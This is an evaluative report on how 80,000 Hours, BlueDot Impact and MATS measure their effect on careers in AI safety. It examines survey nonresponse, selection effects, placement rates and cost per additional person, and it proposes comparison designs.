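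If every respondent had been exactly at the 30% threshold, the expected number of changes caused by 80,000 Hours would be about 80, rising to 266 if every respondent had been certain. The true figure could be below 80, because respondents supplied the probabilities themselves and Cotra's interviews showed that people's first answers could be too generous. The condition also doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of change, since somebody who would have taken the same job two years later could reasonably answer either way.

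The 26% also depends on who answered the survey. 80,000 Hours advertised it widely, but staff also emailed everyone they had advised, people who had said 80,000 Hours helped with a specific job, and people whose plan changes they had already rated. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. This is a good way to find successes, but it makes the 26% very weak evidence about users in general. Most respondents also had other influences: 61% had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours, and 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their career plans.

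Small technical details can affect the count. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter invitation from its home page, which cut sign-ups by about 40% for roughly eight months. Newsletter subscribers are much more likely to fill in the impact survey, so staff thought the change might also have made their evaluation worse. In 2022, a coding error meant that a significant part of the user survey's audience missed 14 key questions, and staff had to email those people afterwards.

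### What 80,000 Hours reports now

By March 2023, staff had not repeated the 2020 case studies. The next full review, 80,000 Hours (2025), covers 2023 to mid-2025 and mostly gives usage figures for each service. It calls these "lead metrics", meaning measures that change before the outcome does, and notes that the organisation thinks other things matter too.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
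| Hours people spent with its content | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 279,037 | 428,532 | 562,535 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |
| Applications for advice | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Spending | $6.66 million | $9.09 million | $10.38 million |

Whether 80,000 Hours grew between 2022 and 2024 depends on the measure. Newsletter subscribers doubled, hours spent with its content rose by 30%, and spending rose by 56%. The number of advising calls fell by 7%, even though applications rose by two thirds. Staff say they raised the bar for accepting applicants, which reduced calls by about 20% and suggests they weren't trying to maximise the number of calls.

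Paid marketing is the clearest example of a conflict between reach and results. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and the results generally met or beat expectations. But in the second quarter of 2025, staff analysed the impact and concluded that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as they wanted, so they decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

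There had been earlier signs of this. In the 2023 discussion, the staff member who ran marketing wrote that people who discovered 80,000 Hours through marketing were, on average, less interested in the advice. She also said that people take about two years on average to go from first hearing of 80,000 Hours to making an important career change. Marketing had only grown substantially in the second half of 2022, so staff couldn't have expected to see many of the resulting career changes before late 2024, though newsletter sign-ups would have looked good from the start.

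80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 links the cut to slower newsletter growth and a fall in website visits. This is fairly good evidence that the organisation doesn't simply try to raise the numbers it publishes.

80,000 Hours still counts some placements, mainly through two services. Its job board led to 142 known placements in 2024, including volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. Staff thought the true number could be up to three times that. They later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more. As with the small plan changes in 2016 and 2018, the total depends partly on how hard staff look. The same survey found that the board was sending employers more low-quality candidates than in 2024. A person who finds a vacancy on the board might also have found it elsewhere.

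Staff at the headhunting service, which sends employers lists of possible candidates, try harder to isolate its effect. Between 2023 and the 2025 review, they ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that the searches had affected to some extent. For 15 of these, they checked that the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate and that the candidate had not applied another way. This is a much more convincing test than asking candidates whether 80,000 Hours helped, although the employer might still have found somebody else eventually.

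Twenty-four placements from 491 searches is about 5%. That probably understates the success rate, since staff did more than half of the searches in 2025 and hiring takes time. The number of searches has also become a poor measure of effort. Automation cut the human work per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, and staff did 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, up from a previous quarterly record of 47.

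By late 2025 the team had decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. It also reported 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager contacted and hadn't known about before. A lead comes well before a job, but it is quicker to count than a placement, and the measure at least excludes candidates the hiring manager already knew about.

The latest figures are higher. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, reported that the service had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025 and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. "Helped to place" could be a looser standard than the one used for the 15 cases, so combining the numbers would be risky. De Santis also noted that about half of the people employers hired for these roles had never been in the candidate database.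 Expanding the database might therefore do more good than running more searches.

### Retreat or honest limit

80,000 Hours has published much less evidence about career changes since 2019. Its annual review for that year was 109 pages long, the 2020 review was 42, and the one for 2021 and 2022 was 14, not counting appendices. The 2025 review was deliberately minimal and, according to its introduction, its brevity made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. In *Organisational reviews*, 80,000 Hours now promises shorter updates every six months.

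It makes sense to produce an estimate less often if it takes a lot of staff time, is uncertain and rarely changes anyone's decision. Staff found that donors gave the cost-effectiveness analyses little weight, or preferred to look at the underlying evidence and do their own analysis. Many donors hadn't found the old points useful either, and staff often hadn't found them useful for setting priorities. Combining the 2021 and 2022 reviews saved hundreds of hours of staff time.

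The organisation still asks who benefits. In 2025 it hired someone to lead its analysis of impact and strategy. Under its 2026 strategy, a central team is responsible for evaluation, and the growth team aims for "long-run, impact-adjusted engagement" instead of engagement alone. Individual programmes sometimes evaluate themselves too. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for career advisers, lists impact evaluation as something a new adviser could take on alongside 10 to 12 calls a week. That may be practical, but someone who gives the advice would then be responsible for judging whether it works.

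Publishing activity counts seems mostly honest, since 80,000 Hours doesn't claim that an hour of video is worth a fixed amount of research, and it says its figures are incomplete. But outsiders can check less than before. Cotra could test the 2018 claims because they were about particular people she could ask. There is no similar way to find out whether 578,733 hours of reading, listening and watching changed anything. The marketing decision came from an internal analysis, and the review gives its conclusion but not how staff decided which users were promising.

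Large donors may be able to see more. In November 2020, 80,000 Hours gave a couple of its biggest donors a private version of its annual review, and it published an edited version the following May. Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish detailed accounts of people's careers, but an outside interviewer could recheck a small random sample of career changes each year and publish only the totals, including how many turned out to be speed-ups. This would cost much less than a full DIPY analysis.

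Some corrections take even less work. In 2025, High Impact Professionals, a small organisation that helps experienced professionals move into careers with more social impact, removed "a small number" of career transitions from its earlier counts because they had not happened in the end. It claimed more than 50 transitions for 2025, across causes and not only in AI safety, with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. This kind of correction only requires someone to ask whether the person took the job, whereas Cotra's recheck required guessing what would have happened otherwise.

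## BlueDot Impact's courses and the count of people trained

BlueDot Impact's best-known figure is the number of people who have taken its courses, which was more than 10,000 by November 2026. This measures an earlier stage than the career changes 80,000 Hours tried to count. BlueDot has also followed up with the people on one early course, which gives a rough indication of how many of the people it trains become additional workers in the field.

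BlueDot Impact teaches free online courses in groups of about eight. In a typical week, students spend two or three hours on readings and then two hours in a discussion with a facilitator. They can usually spread a course over five weeks or do it in five days, at about five hours a day. Most people start with AGI Strategy, which introduces where AI is heading and what could go wrong, and needs no technical background. They can then specialise in technical AI safety, governance or biosecurity (pandemics and biological attacks).

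### What "trained" means

On its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact gives the number of people trained as "10,000+" and explains that this many "have taken" its group courses. Its home page calls them alumni. BlueDot doesn't give a separate number for people who finished, so the figure is probably closer to enrolments than to completions. The figure also includes biosecurity students, and it isn't clear whether somebody who takes two courses counts twice.

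Many people who start a course don't finish it. In its review of the AI Alignment course that began in June 2024, BlueDot Impact reported that 67% of participants attended session 8, near the end of the course, and 50% submitted a project. Judges rated 56% of those projects as high quality, so about 28% of participants submitted a high-quality project. Any of these three groups could reasonably be counted as the people trained. The share of participants who submitted a project had risen from 17% on the February 2023 course and 36% on the March 2024 course.

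Staff said that participants learned about the field very well, but that the course did an "okay, but not excellent, job" on motivation and skills. They said participants' research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, mostly went from poor to okay.

The courses have also become shorter. According to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, written around the start of 2024, they took about five hours a week for two to three months, or roughly 40 to 65 hours. They now take 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot Impact's *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, a job advertisement from mid-2025, praises a former employee for cutting the governance course from 12 weeks to 5. Shorter courses make it easier to raise the count of people trained, but they may well also be better for a civil servant with a full-time job. Staff thought that adding a week to the June 2024 course had probably lowered attendance.

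The number of people trained can grow while the total amount of teaching shrinks. The same advertisement set out a plan to train about 100,000 people a year by 2027 through The Future of AI, which BlueDot has elsewhere described as a two-hour, self-paced introduction. That would be 200,000 hours of study a year, less than the 250,000 hours that 10,000 people would spend on a 25-hour course. BlueDot's current figure of 10,000 seems to exclude the self-paced course, because it refers to courses taken in groups, but it may include short group courses such as the six-hour one in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*.

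### From 400 participants to 10,000

BlueDot Impact began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and became a separate organisation in August 2022. The table combines figures it published at different times, including one from its March 2026 home page, which Longterm Wiki saved, and one it posted on a recruitment site that spring.

| Date | Total so far | What BlueDot called them |
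|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | participants |
| Early 2024 | over 2,000 | graduates of AI safety courses |
| Mid-2025 | over 5,000 | people trained |
| March 2026 | over 6,000 | alumni |
| Spring 2026 | over 7,000 | people trained |
| November 2026 | over 10,000 | people trained, alumni |

The growth is clearly real, but the early figures are inconsistent. The timeline in *About us* lists 900 people trained in 2023. Adding the 400 from 2022 gives 1,300, but BlueDot had earlier claimed more than 2,000 graduates for the same two years. The later figures are more consistent. Another 3,500 people in 2024 would bring the total to 4,800, just short of the 5,000 BlueDot reported in mid-2025.

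BlueDot's funding has also grown quickly, from a total of about $34 million raised by late 2025 to $71 million a year later. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists a three-year grant to BlueDot of $25.6 million. Total funding divided by the 10,000 people trained, or $7,100 each, is a bad estimate of what a course costs, because BlueDot has given away $12.6 million in grants and part of the rest is for future years, when it plans to grow from 20 staff to 50.

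### What happened to the 2022 students

BlueDot's study of its 2022 AI alignment course provides the best evidence about cost and results. BlueDot's founders ran the course while they still worked for an effective altruism group in Cambridge. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of £440 per student.

Staff judged who was already working on AI safety from the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in the field and career plans. They counted 18 of the 342 people (5%) as already in the field. To find out what people did later, staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were now working on AI safety roughly full-time, which is 36% of the 342, though BlueDot reports 37%.

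The study has some strengths. It counts everyone who received an offer, so people who dropped out stay in the denominator. Staff also searched for people online instead of relying only on those who answered the survey. But BlueDot calls the 123 people graduates even though it had no reliable record in 2022 of who attended or did the readings, so some of them may have come to only two sessions.

Its two counts also used different methods. Staff took the starting figure from people's answers on a form and the later one from a wide search for evidence of AI safety work, which could find cases that a form would miss. Whether someone's work counts also depends partly on motive. A doctoral student who makes image classifiers more reliable might count only if she has written about AI risk, for example on a blog.

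The increase from 18 to 123 is 105 people. Of these, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they had either other plans or none. BlueDot compared their applications with what they did later and with their survey answers, and concluded that most would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting in. BlueDot claims that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

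The course cost about £150,500 (342 × £440). If it caused all 105 people to enter the field, the cost per person was about £1,430. If it caused only the 20 with no earlier interest to enter, the cost per person was about £7,500. The actual figure depends on how many of the 324 people who weren't yet in the field would have entered it anyway.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Number of people | Extra people because of the course | Cost per extra person |
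|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 105 | £1,430 |
| 10% | 32 | 73 | £2,060 |
| 20% | 65 | 40 | £3,760 |
| 26% | 85 | 20 | £7,520 |
| 30% | 97 | 8 | £18,800 |

The cost rises slowly at first and then very fast, because the actual share who entered was 32%. An error of four percentage points barely changes the cost near the top of the table but more than doubles it near the bottom.

Even £18,800 would be less than the stipend and computing budget for one MATS fellow, so the course would still have been cheap if BlueDot were wrong about most of its influence. But the £440 excludes what other organisations later spent on these people, some of whom probably went on to fellowships that cost far more.

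The table also omits the benefit of BlueDot bringing people into the field sooner. If the 20 people each stay in the field for five years, they add 100 years of work. Bringing in the other 85 six months sooner would add about 42 more years, much less than the 425 they would add if the course had caused their whole five years.

### Why before and after isn't enough

A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing would have changed without the programme. For the 2022 course, this means assuming that all 324 people outside the field would have stayed outside it for two years. That is very unlikely, because they had just applied for a course on AI alignment.

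The field was also growing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next year far more people, including people in government, became interested in AI and its risks. Many of the jobs that alumni held by January 2024 may not have existed when they applied to the course. The UK government, for example, only set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Any group of young people interested in AI safety would probably have contained more full-time safety workers in 2024 than in 2022.

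The field's small size makes it harder to tell how much the course contributed. Hilton estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in January 2023, and a year later BlueDot found 123 alumni of a single course working in it. The field had grown by then and the definitions may differ, but the course was evidently one of the main ways in. If most people who were about to enter the field took the course first, the number of alumni working in it would rise as the field grew, even if the course taught them nothing.

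BlueDot tries to deal with this by splitting the 105 by their earlier plans, which helps. But wanting a career in AI safety is very different from having one, and BlueDot doesn't give the earlier plans of the 219 people who had no full-time AI safety work in 2024. If 90 of the 324 had wanted to enter the field and 85 of them did, those 85 would look likely to have entered it without the course. If 250 had wanted to and 85 did, wanting to was a weak predictor, and the course could have made much more of a difference. BlueDot already has these plans on the application forms.

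The figure of 20 could be too low or too high. Applicants have a reason to sound keen on a form that decides whether they get a place, so some of the 85 may not have been very serious about AI safety until they took the course. But someone with no career plans who signs up for a course on AI alignment is already a bit curious, and the news in 2023 might have been enough to bring them into the field without the course.

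### Following up people who didn't take the course

The 108 applicants BlueDot turned away in 2022 would make a useful comparison group, since staff have their CVs and could look them up in the same way. If 16 of them (15%) had entered AI safety by 2024, and participants would have done so at the same rate without the course, then 49 of the 324 participants would have entered anyway and the course added about 56 people to the field.

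With only 108 people, that would still be a rough estimate. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, which means between 34 and 79 extra people. The larger problem is that the applicants BlueDot rejected were presumably weaker or less committed on average. They would have been less likely to enter the field even if they had been just as lucky in getting onto courses, so the comparison would make the course look better than it was.

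Some rejected applicants may have taken the course anyway, by applying again or joining a local version. BlueDot estimated in *Who we are* that more than 100 local groups used its curricula. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, for example, currently follows the BlueDot curriculum over five Monday evenings with 10 to 12 people. If many rejected applicants took the course in these ways, the comparison would make it look less useful than it was. Rejection could also put some people off the field altogether, which would make the course look more useful than it was.

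Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would remove some of the difference in ability between those accepted and those rejected, and a lottery among borderline applicants would remove nearly all of it. The 2022 course was short of facilitators, so staff could have allocated the last 50 or 100 places at random without teaching fewer people. Results from one course would have been noisy, but BlueDot now runs courses every month and could combine the results from many of them.

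People who enrol and then drop out are a flawed comparison group, even though BlueDot now tracks attendance automatically. Their reasons for leaving are closely connected to their careers. One student may stop coming because she has lost interest in AI safety, and another because he has just started a job in it. Dropouts have also already taken some of the course.

In BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, professionals had the highest attendance, at 7.6 sessions on average, while PhD students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project. Comparing people who finish with people who don't would therefore partly compare these groups. It would be better to study students who left because their discussion group closed, as happened to some in June 2024 when other members stopped turning up, since their leaving depended less on their own motivation.

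### How many newcomers the field can use

BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". If that applied to all 10,000 people it has trained, 2,500 would be in such roles. Dewi Erwan, its chief executive, said on BlueDot Impact's podcast in October 2026 that two to three thousand people in the world work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot graduates can't be nearly the whole field, so either the 25% covers a much smaller group who finished recent courses, or "impactful roles" includes a lot of work that Erwan would not count, such as jobs in biosecurity.

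BlueDot also bases its case for training many people on Erwan's number. Around the end of 2025, BlueDot Impact wrote that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that this needed to reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios", which would require the field to more than double every year. BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* makes the more modest claim that AI safety "needs thousands more people". If either claim is right, a programme that trains 50 people a year is far too small, however good it is.

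BlueDot also has a reasonable argument that broad courses find people whom selective programmes miss. It accepted 76% of applicants in 2022, whereas many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%. When a fellowship gets thousands of applications, staff can spend only a few minutes on each, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. A free part-time course lets a mid-career engineer or civil servant find out whether the field suits them without leaving their job. The 20 people from 2022 with no earlier interest are the best evidence for this argument, since they would have had no reason to apply for a research fellowship.

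Credentials were also a poor guide to project quality on the March 2024 course. Among PhD students, 27% produced high-quality projects, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors. This may only be because professors are busy, but an admissions process that favoured the most senior academics would still have chosen the group with the lowest rate.

The main objection is that the field can't use this many beginners. Research fellowships alone were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about equal to Erwan's estimate of the number of people working in the whole field. New researchers need supervision, but organisations struggle most to hire the experienced researchers and research managers who could provide it. Organisations can't spare the time to supervise, so they look for candidates who can work independently from the start. Recent AI systems have pushed hiring further towards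 experienced people.

Suppose the field has 2,500 people, a fifth of them can supervise, and each supervisor takes on three newcomers a year. The field can then absorb 1,500 newcomers a year. Training another 5,000 people wouldn't raise that limit, though it would give employers more choice, and the people they hire might be somewhat better. If BlueDot's alumni took all 1,500 places, BlueDot could report a record year for placements even if the field would have grown just as much without its courses.

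Outside research, openings for operations staff and other generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers find almost none of them suitable. They want people who have management experience and also understand AI safety. A 25-hour course can give an experienced manager a decent understanding of AI safety, so more training could help a great deal if it reached such people rather than recent graduates, who would still lack the management experience. However, many experienced people who take these courses still struggle to find roles.

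The limit can also rise, because today's newcomers can supervise others in a few years and founders create jobs. BlueDot seems to have accepted much of this. In late 2025 it began looking for "serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent", and it had attracted 15 founders to its AGI Strategy course who had each raised at least $1 million. It now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to change career or start a project, so they can begin without waiting for a vacancy. These grants could complicate BlueDot's placement figures, because a graduate living on one might count as a success.

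Its recruitment has become more targeted too. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, which describes the projects Erwan would supervise for MATS fellows in 2026, suggests trying to win over particular groups such as maths olympiad winners, elite military units and product managers at fast-growing startups, a much narrower approach than having 300 people a day take a two-hour course.

Plenty of people seem to want to found something. keesbrinkmans (2026), in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, described launching a two-week programme for would-be founders within days of getting funding. It drew five sign-ups in its first two days, three of them spam, but soon had 30 participants and was turning away people the organisers thought were excellent. They made that judgement before the programme started, so it's too early to know whether any of the 30 will create jobs for other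 people.

### Getting a job and solving a problem

BlueDot's recent writing puts less weight on getting people hired. On 11 November 2026 it published Li-Lian Ang's post *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*. *About us* similarly advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve "rather than from the jobs that are open". In September, Erwan had introduced BlueDot's strategy by saying that the most important problems "still need owners".

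This is a sensible response to a shortage of openings. If a thousand people apply for the same 50 jobs at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, most will be disappointed, but some of them might find useful work that nobody has advertised. The advice is harder to follow for people with rent to pay or little experience, and those who start on their own get less of the supervision that beginners need.

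BlueDot still promises a career in AI safety "fast" on its home page, and beneath that it gives the share of graduates who find roles within six months. A graduate who took the first job on offer at an AI company would count towards that share, but one who followed the advice in the November post might not, because they could spend those six months talking to experts and testing an idea.

Counting the important problems that have a capable person in charge would be closer to what BlueDot says it wants, but staff would have to decide which problems are important and who is capable. The numbers would also be small. When BlueDot looked into stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic, it knew of fewer than ten people in the world working on them full-time. One good founder would make a noticeable difference there but would add only one person to the count of 10,000 trained.

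## MATS: alumni placement rates and the effect of selection

MATS reports that 75% to 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. But it accepts only about 5% of applicants, so many of its fellows were probably close to a career in the field before they arrived. By comparison, BlueDot Impact offered places to 76% of applicants to its 2022 course, and two years later 36% of those people were working on AI safety.

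### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London. Each gets a mentor, a stipend, a computing budget and a research manager who helps plan the project and keep it moving, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. In an interview around the start of 2026 for Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of six months or more. The stipend and computing budget total about $30,000 over ten weeks, but Kidd said most fellows spend far less than their computing budget, so the actual cost is probably well below that.

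The most detailed account of admissions is *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026. Whoever wrote it seems to have had MATS's application files and mentors' ratings, but it has no named publisher, so it shouldn't be treated as MATS's own work. According to it, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out the weakest applications and graded the rest. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. About 120 got offers and another 63 went on a waiting list.

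MATS accepted 5.5% of all applicants to one cohort, and 20% of those who reached the last stage. For an earlier cohort, Kidd reports that it accepted 4% or 5% of the people who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors.

Fellows need evidence that they can do research, but they don't need impressive degrees. Kidd said their median age is 27, about 20% have no bachelor's degree and about 15% have a PhD. He advised applicants to take a BlueDot course, build their own projects and try other fellowships first.

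### The 2024 alumni survey

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni.

Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on "AI alignment/control", which roughly means getting AI systems to do what people intend, or limiting the damage if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these two groups to get its main result, 78%. One person, or 1.4%, was working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful).

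More than a third of that 78% were therefore independent researchers. Some people prefer to work this way, and some do it because they can't find a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had found short-term grants too stressful.

In the same survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% of the alumni who got this far said MATS had not contributed to their progress. This is encouraging, but a programme can help someone get a job they would have got anyway.

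Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people can publish without peer review. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is presumably 78% of those who had published, since only 68% of respondents had.

The 78% figure combines "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication needed MATS and "probably" means 75%. We would then expect about 20% of the publications to have needed MATS if all 78% had answered "possibly", and about 59% if they had all answered "probably".

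The question also covers research that people did during the fellowship, when MATS was giving them time, money and a mentor. Most of those papers and posts probably wouldn't exist without it. It would be more useful to know what the same people would have worked on instead, and whether that work would have been worse. Smaller groups reported other benefits: 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the quality "much higher".

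MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had made any of these outcomes worse. Many said no, but one former machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another felt out of place in the AI safety community afterwards and became less involved.

### What the missing replies could change

The 78% describes only the 46% of alumni who answered the survey, and alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply.

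The share of all alumni working in AI safety could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%. It is 36% (0.78 × 0.46) if none of the alumni who didn't reply work in the field, and 90% if all of them do, since they make up the other 54% of alumni.

| Share of non-respondents in the field | Share of all alumni in the field |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

Neither extreme is likely. Some of the non-respondents are probably researchers who were too busy to answer the survey. But even if half of the non-respondents were in the field, which doesn't seem pessimistic, the true figure would be 15 points lower than the published one.

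Nonresponse also affects a smaller follow-up. In 2024, 36 fellows continued their research in a four-month extension, and MATS contacted them about five months after it ended. Of the 18 who replied, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. Because the other 18 didn't reply, the share of all 36 in full-time safety work could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

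These results are weaker than the alumni survey's, even though the extension accepted only people with a mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a good research plan. Six of the 18 were doing independent research. Most extension fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did. MATS called the unemployment a "partial failure" of its support for people leaving the programme. However, five months is a fairly short time to find a job, and 18 people is a small sample.

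MATS could reduce the uncertainty by looking up the people who didn't reply, as BlueDot did for its 2022 course. When asked about the alumni survey, MATS staff said they were already researching where each alumnus worked and that the information was usually public.

### The newest figures

MATS has since published several placement rates for much larger groups. The first row below comes from its call for applications to its ninth programme, the second from its call for summer 2026, and the last from its home page. The third comes from *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, an earlier version of the home page.

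| Date | Participants so far | Share working in AI safety or security | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | over 450 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 | over 115 |
| Around January 2026 | 446 | about 80% | over 150 |
| Mid-2026 | over 527 | 80% | over 200 |
| Late 2026 | 631 | 75% | over 220 |

If MATS got the high figures by looking up nearly all its alumni, they are good evidence that the people who didn't answer the 2024 survey were not very different from those who did. But MATS doesn't explain how it got them. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd first described the 80% as people with permanent jobs in AI safety, then said it included independent researchers on grants. It's also unclear whether MATS counts people who are still in its own extension. Three quarters of fellows stay on for it, so counting them could raise the rate considerably for recent cohorts.

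The fall from 80% to 75% may not mean much, because many of the 104 people added between the two counts had just finished the fellowship. If both percentages cover every participant, about 422 people were working in AI safety in mid-2026 and 473 a few months later, so only about half of those added would have been in the field. The 2025 figure avoided this problem by leaving out recent graduates. The trend would be easier to follow if MATS always reported the rate at a fixed time, such as two years after each cohort ended.

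MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the same unsigned analysis as the admissions figures. The survey got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts, and the analysis warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The employment figures are hard to use because the summary puts the share of respondents working at an AI safety organisation at 50% to 80% or more in each cohort, while the table shows no cohort below 83%.

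### How much of the placement rate is selection

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, of whom 60 would enter AI safety without it. A few years later, 80 of them work in the field. The placement rate is 80%, but the fellowship's effect is 20 percentage points, because it added 20 people. The other 60 placements reflect who the fellowship admitted rather than what it did for them, which is called a selection effect.

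At $30,000 a fellow, these 100 people would cost $3 million. That is $37,500 per placement but $150,000 per extra person in the field.

Now suppose the admissions staff get better at recognising commitment. In the next cohort, 80 of the 100 would enter the field anyway, and 88 do. The placement rate rises by eight points, but the programme adds only eight people instead of 20. This can happen without anyone trying to raise the placement rate, although a placement target would make it more tempting to select people who would enter the field anyway.

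Nobody knows what share of MATS fellows would have entered the field without the program, but there are reasons to think it is high. In 2023, MATS said that it advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety groups, BlueDot's course, 80,000 Hours' job board and LessWrong. It also said that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, and it required them to know the material in BlueDot's introductory course. These are sensible ways to find people who care about AI safety, but such people are also more likely to enter the field without help.

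Success in the current admissions process also depends on existing connections. *MATS fellow selection* found that, of all types of reference, one from someone at an AI safety organisation best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant. People who had applied before, who are presumably quite determined to work on AI safety, did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they were more likely to get through the early stages.

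On the other hand, intending to work in AI safety is not enough to get a job there, as many BlueDot graduates have found. A typical applicant in 2022 also had fewer other fellowships to choose from, so MATS may have made more difference to its early cohorts than it does now. (Some fellows attend several programmes, which makes it harder to decide which one deserves the credit.)

MATS can also be valuable without changing who enters the field. Thomas Larsen, an early fellow who now works at the AI Futures Project, says in a testimonial for MATS that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. If that were true of everyone on a 12-week programme, each fellow would save about 24 weeks, which is useful but much less than adding a whole career to the field.

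Selection is also part of how the programme helps its fellows. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. A fellowship that admitted people at random would offer less to its strongest fellows. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd said of the most exceptional researchers that "our main job is just to get out of their way".

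### Comparing people on either side of the admission line

MATS could estimate its effect by tracking the applicants it nearly admitted and comparing them with those it narrowly admitted, since the two groups probably differ very little. If 80% of those just above the admission cutoff later work in AI safety, compared with 60% of those just below it, the fellowship is the most likely reason for the difference. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff.

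The useful comparison is between the lowest-ranked applicants who got MATS offers and those on the waiting list. Comparing applicants on either side of the 2026 centralised review's cut-off, at about the 600th applicant, would be much less informative. Mentors almost never ranked applicants from the bottom tenths of the 600, so nearly all applicants on both sides of that cut-off ended up without a place.

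With 63 people in each group, chance alone means that a measured difference of 20 points could reflect a true effect of anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. Combining a year's three cohorts, if they were all this size, would narrow the range to between 11 and 29 points, which is precise enough to be useful to a funder. MATS already has the waitlisted applicants' details, and looking up about 190 of them would take far less work than running a cohort.

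There is some reason to think that applicants near the admissions cutoff are similar. In three past cohorts, fellows' applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave them. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to those ratings. Mentors also disagree about which skills matter most, so an applicant's chances depend partly on which mentor they apply to.

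This evidence isn't conclusive, because only people who got in received ratings. Someone who got in despite a poor coding score was probably strong in some other way, which can hide a real link between coding ability and research performance. So the applications could separate strong applicants from weak ones better across the whole pool than they do among those admitted.

Some people on the waiting list get a place when others decline, so researchers comparing applicants just above and below the admissions cutoff would have to group them by their original position and then adjust for how many actually attended. As at BlueDot, some rejected applicants would also enter the field another way, through a different fellowship or a later MATS cohort. The comparison would then measure the effect of MATS relative to the next best option. That effect might be small even if fellowships as a whole have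 a large one.

The estimate would also apply only to applicants near the admissions cutoff. The top applicants might have entered the field anyway, in which case the average effect across all participants would be lower. But applicants near the cutoff are the right group to study for a funder deciding whether to pay for another 50 places, since they would fill those places.

### Teaching skills and providing a credential

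A fellowship can help people get jobs by making them better researchers or by giving employers a reason to believe they are already good. In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how it had helped them in hiring rounds. The most common answer was increased research or technical skills, at 49%, and 38% said MATS had given them "legible career capital", meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognise.

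The 2025 survey results are similar, but the summary in *Where do MATS alumni go?* misdescribes them. It lists connections and a stronger CV as the most common benefits, with skills mentioned less often. In the table, skills were the most common single answer, with 32 respondents, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three total 75 mentions, though, so the summary is right that much of the benefit comes from being better known and easier to vouch for.

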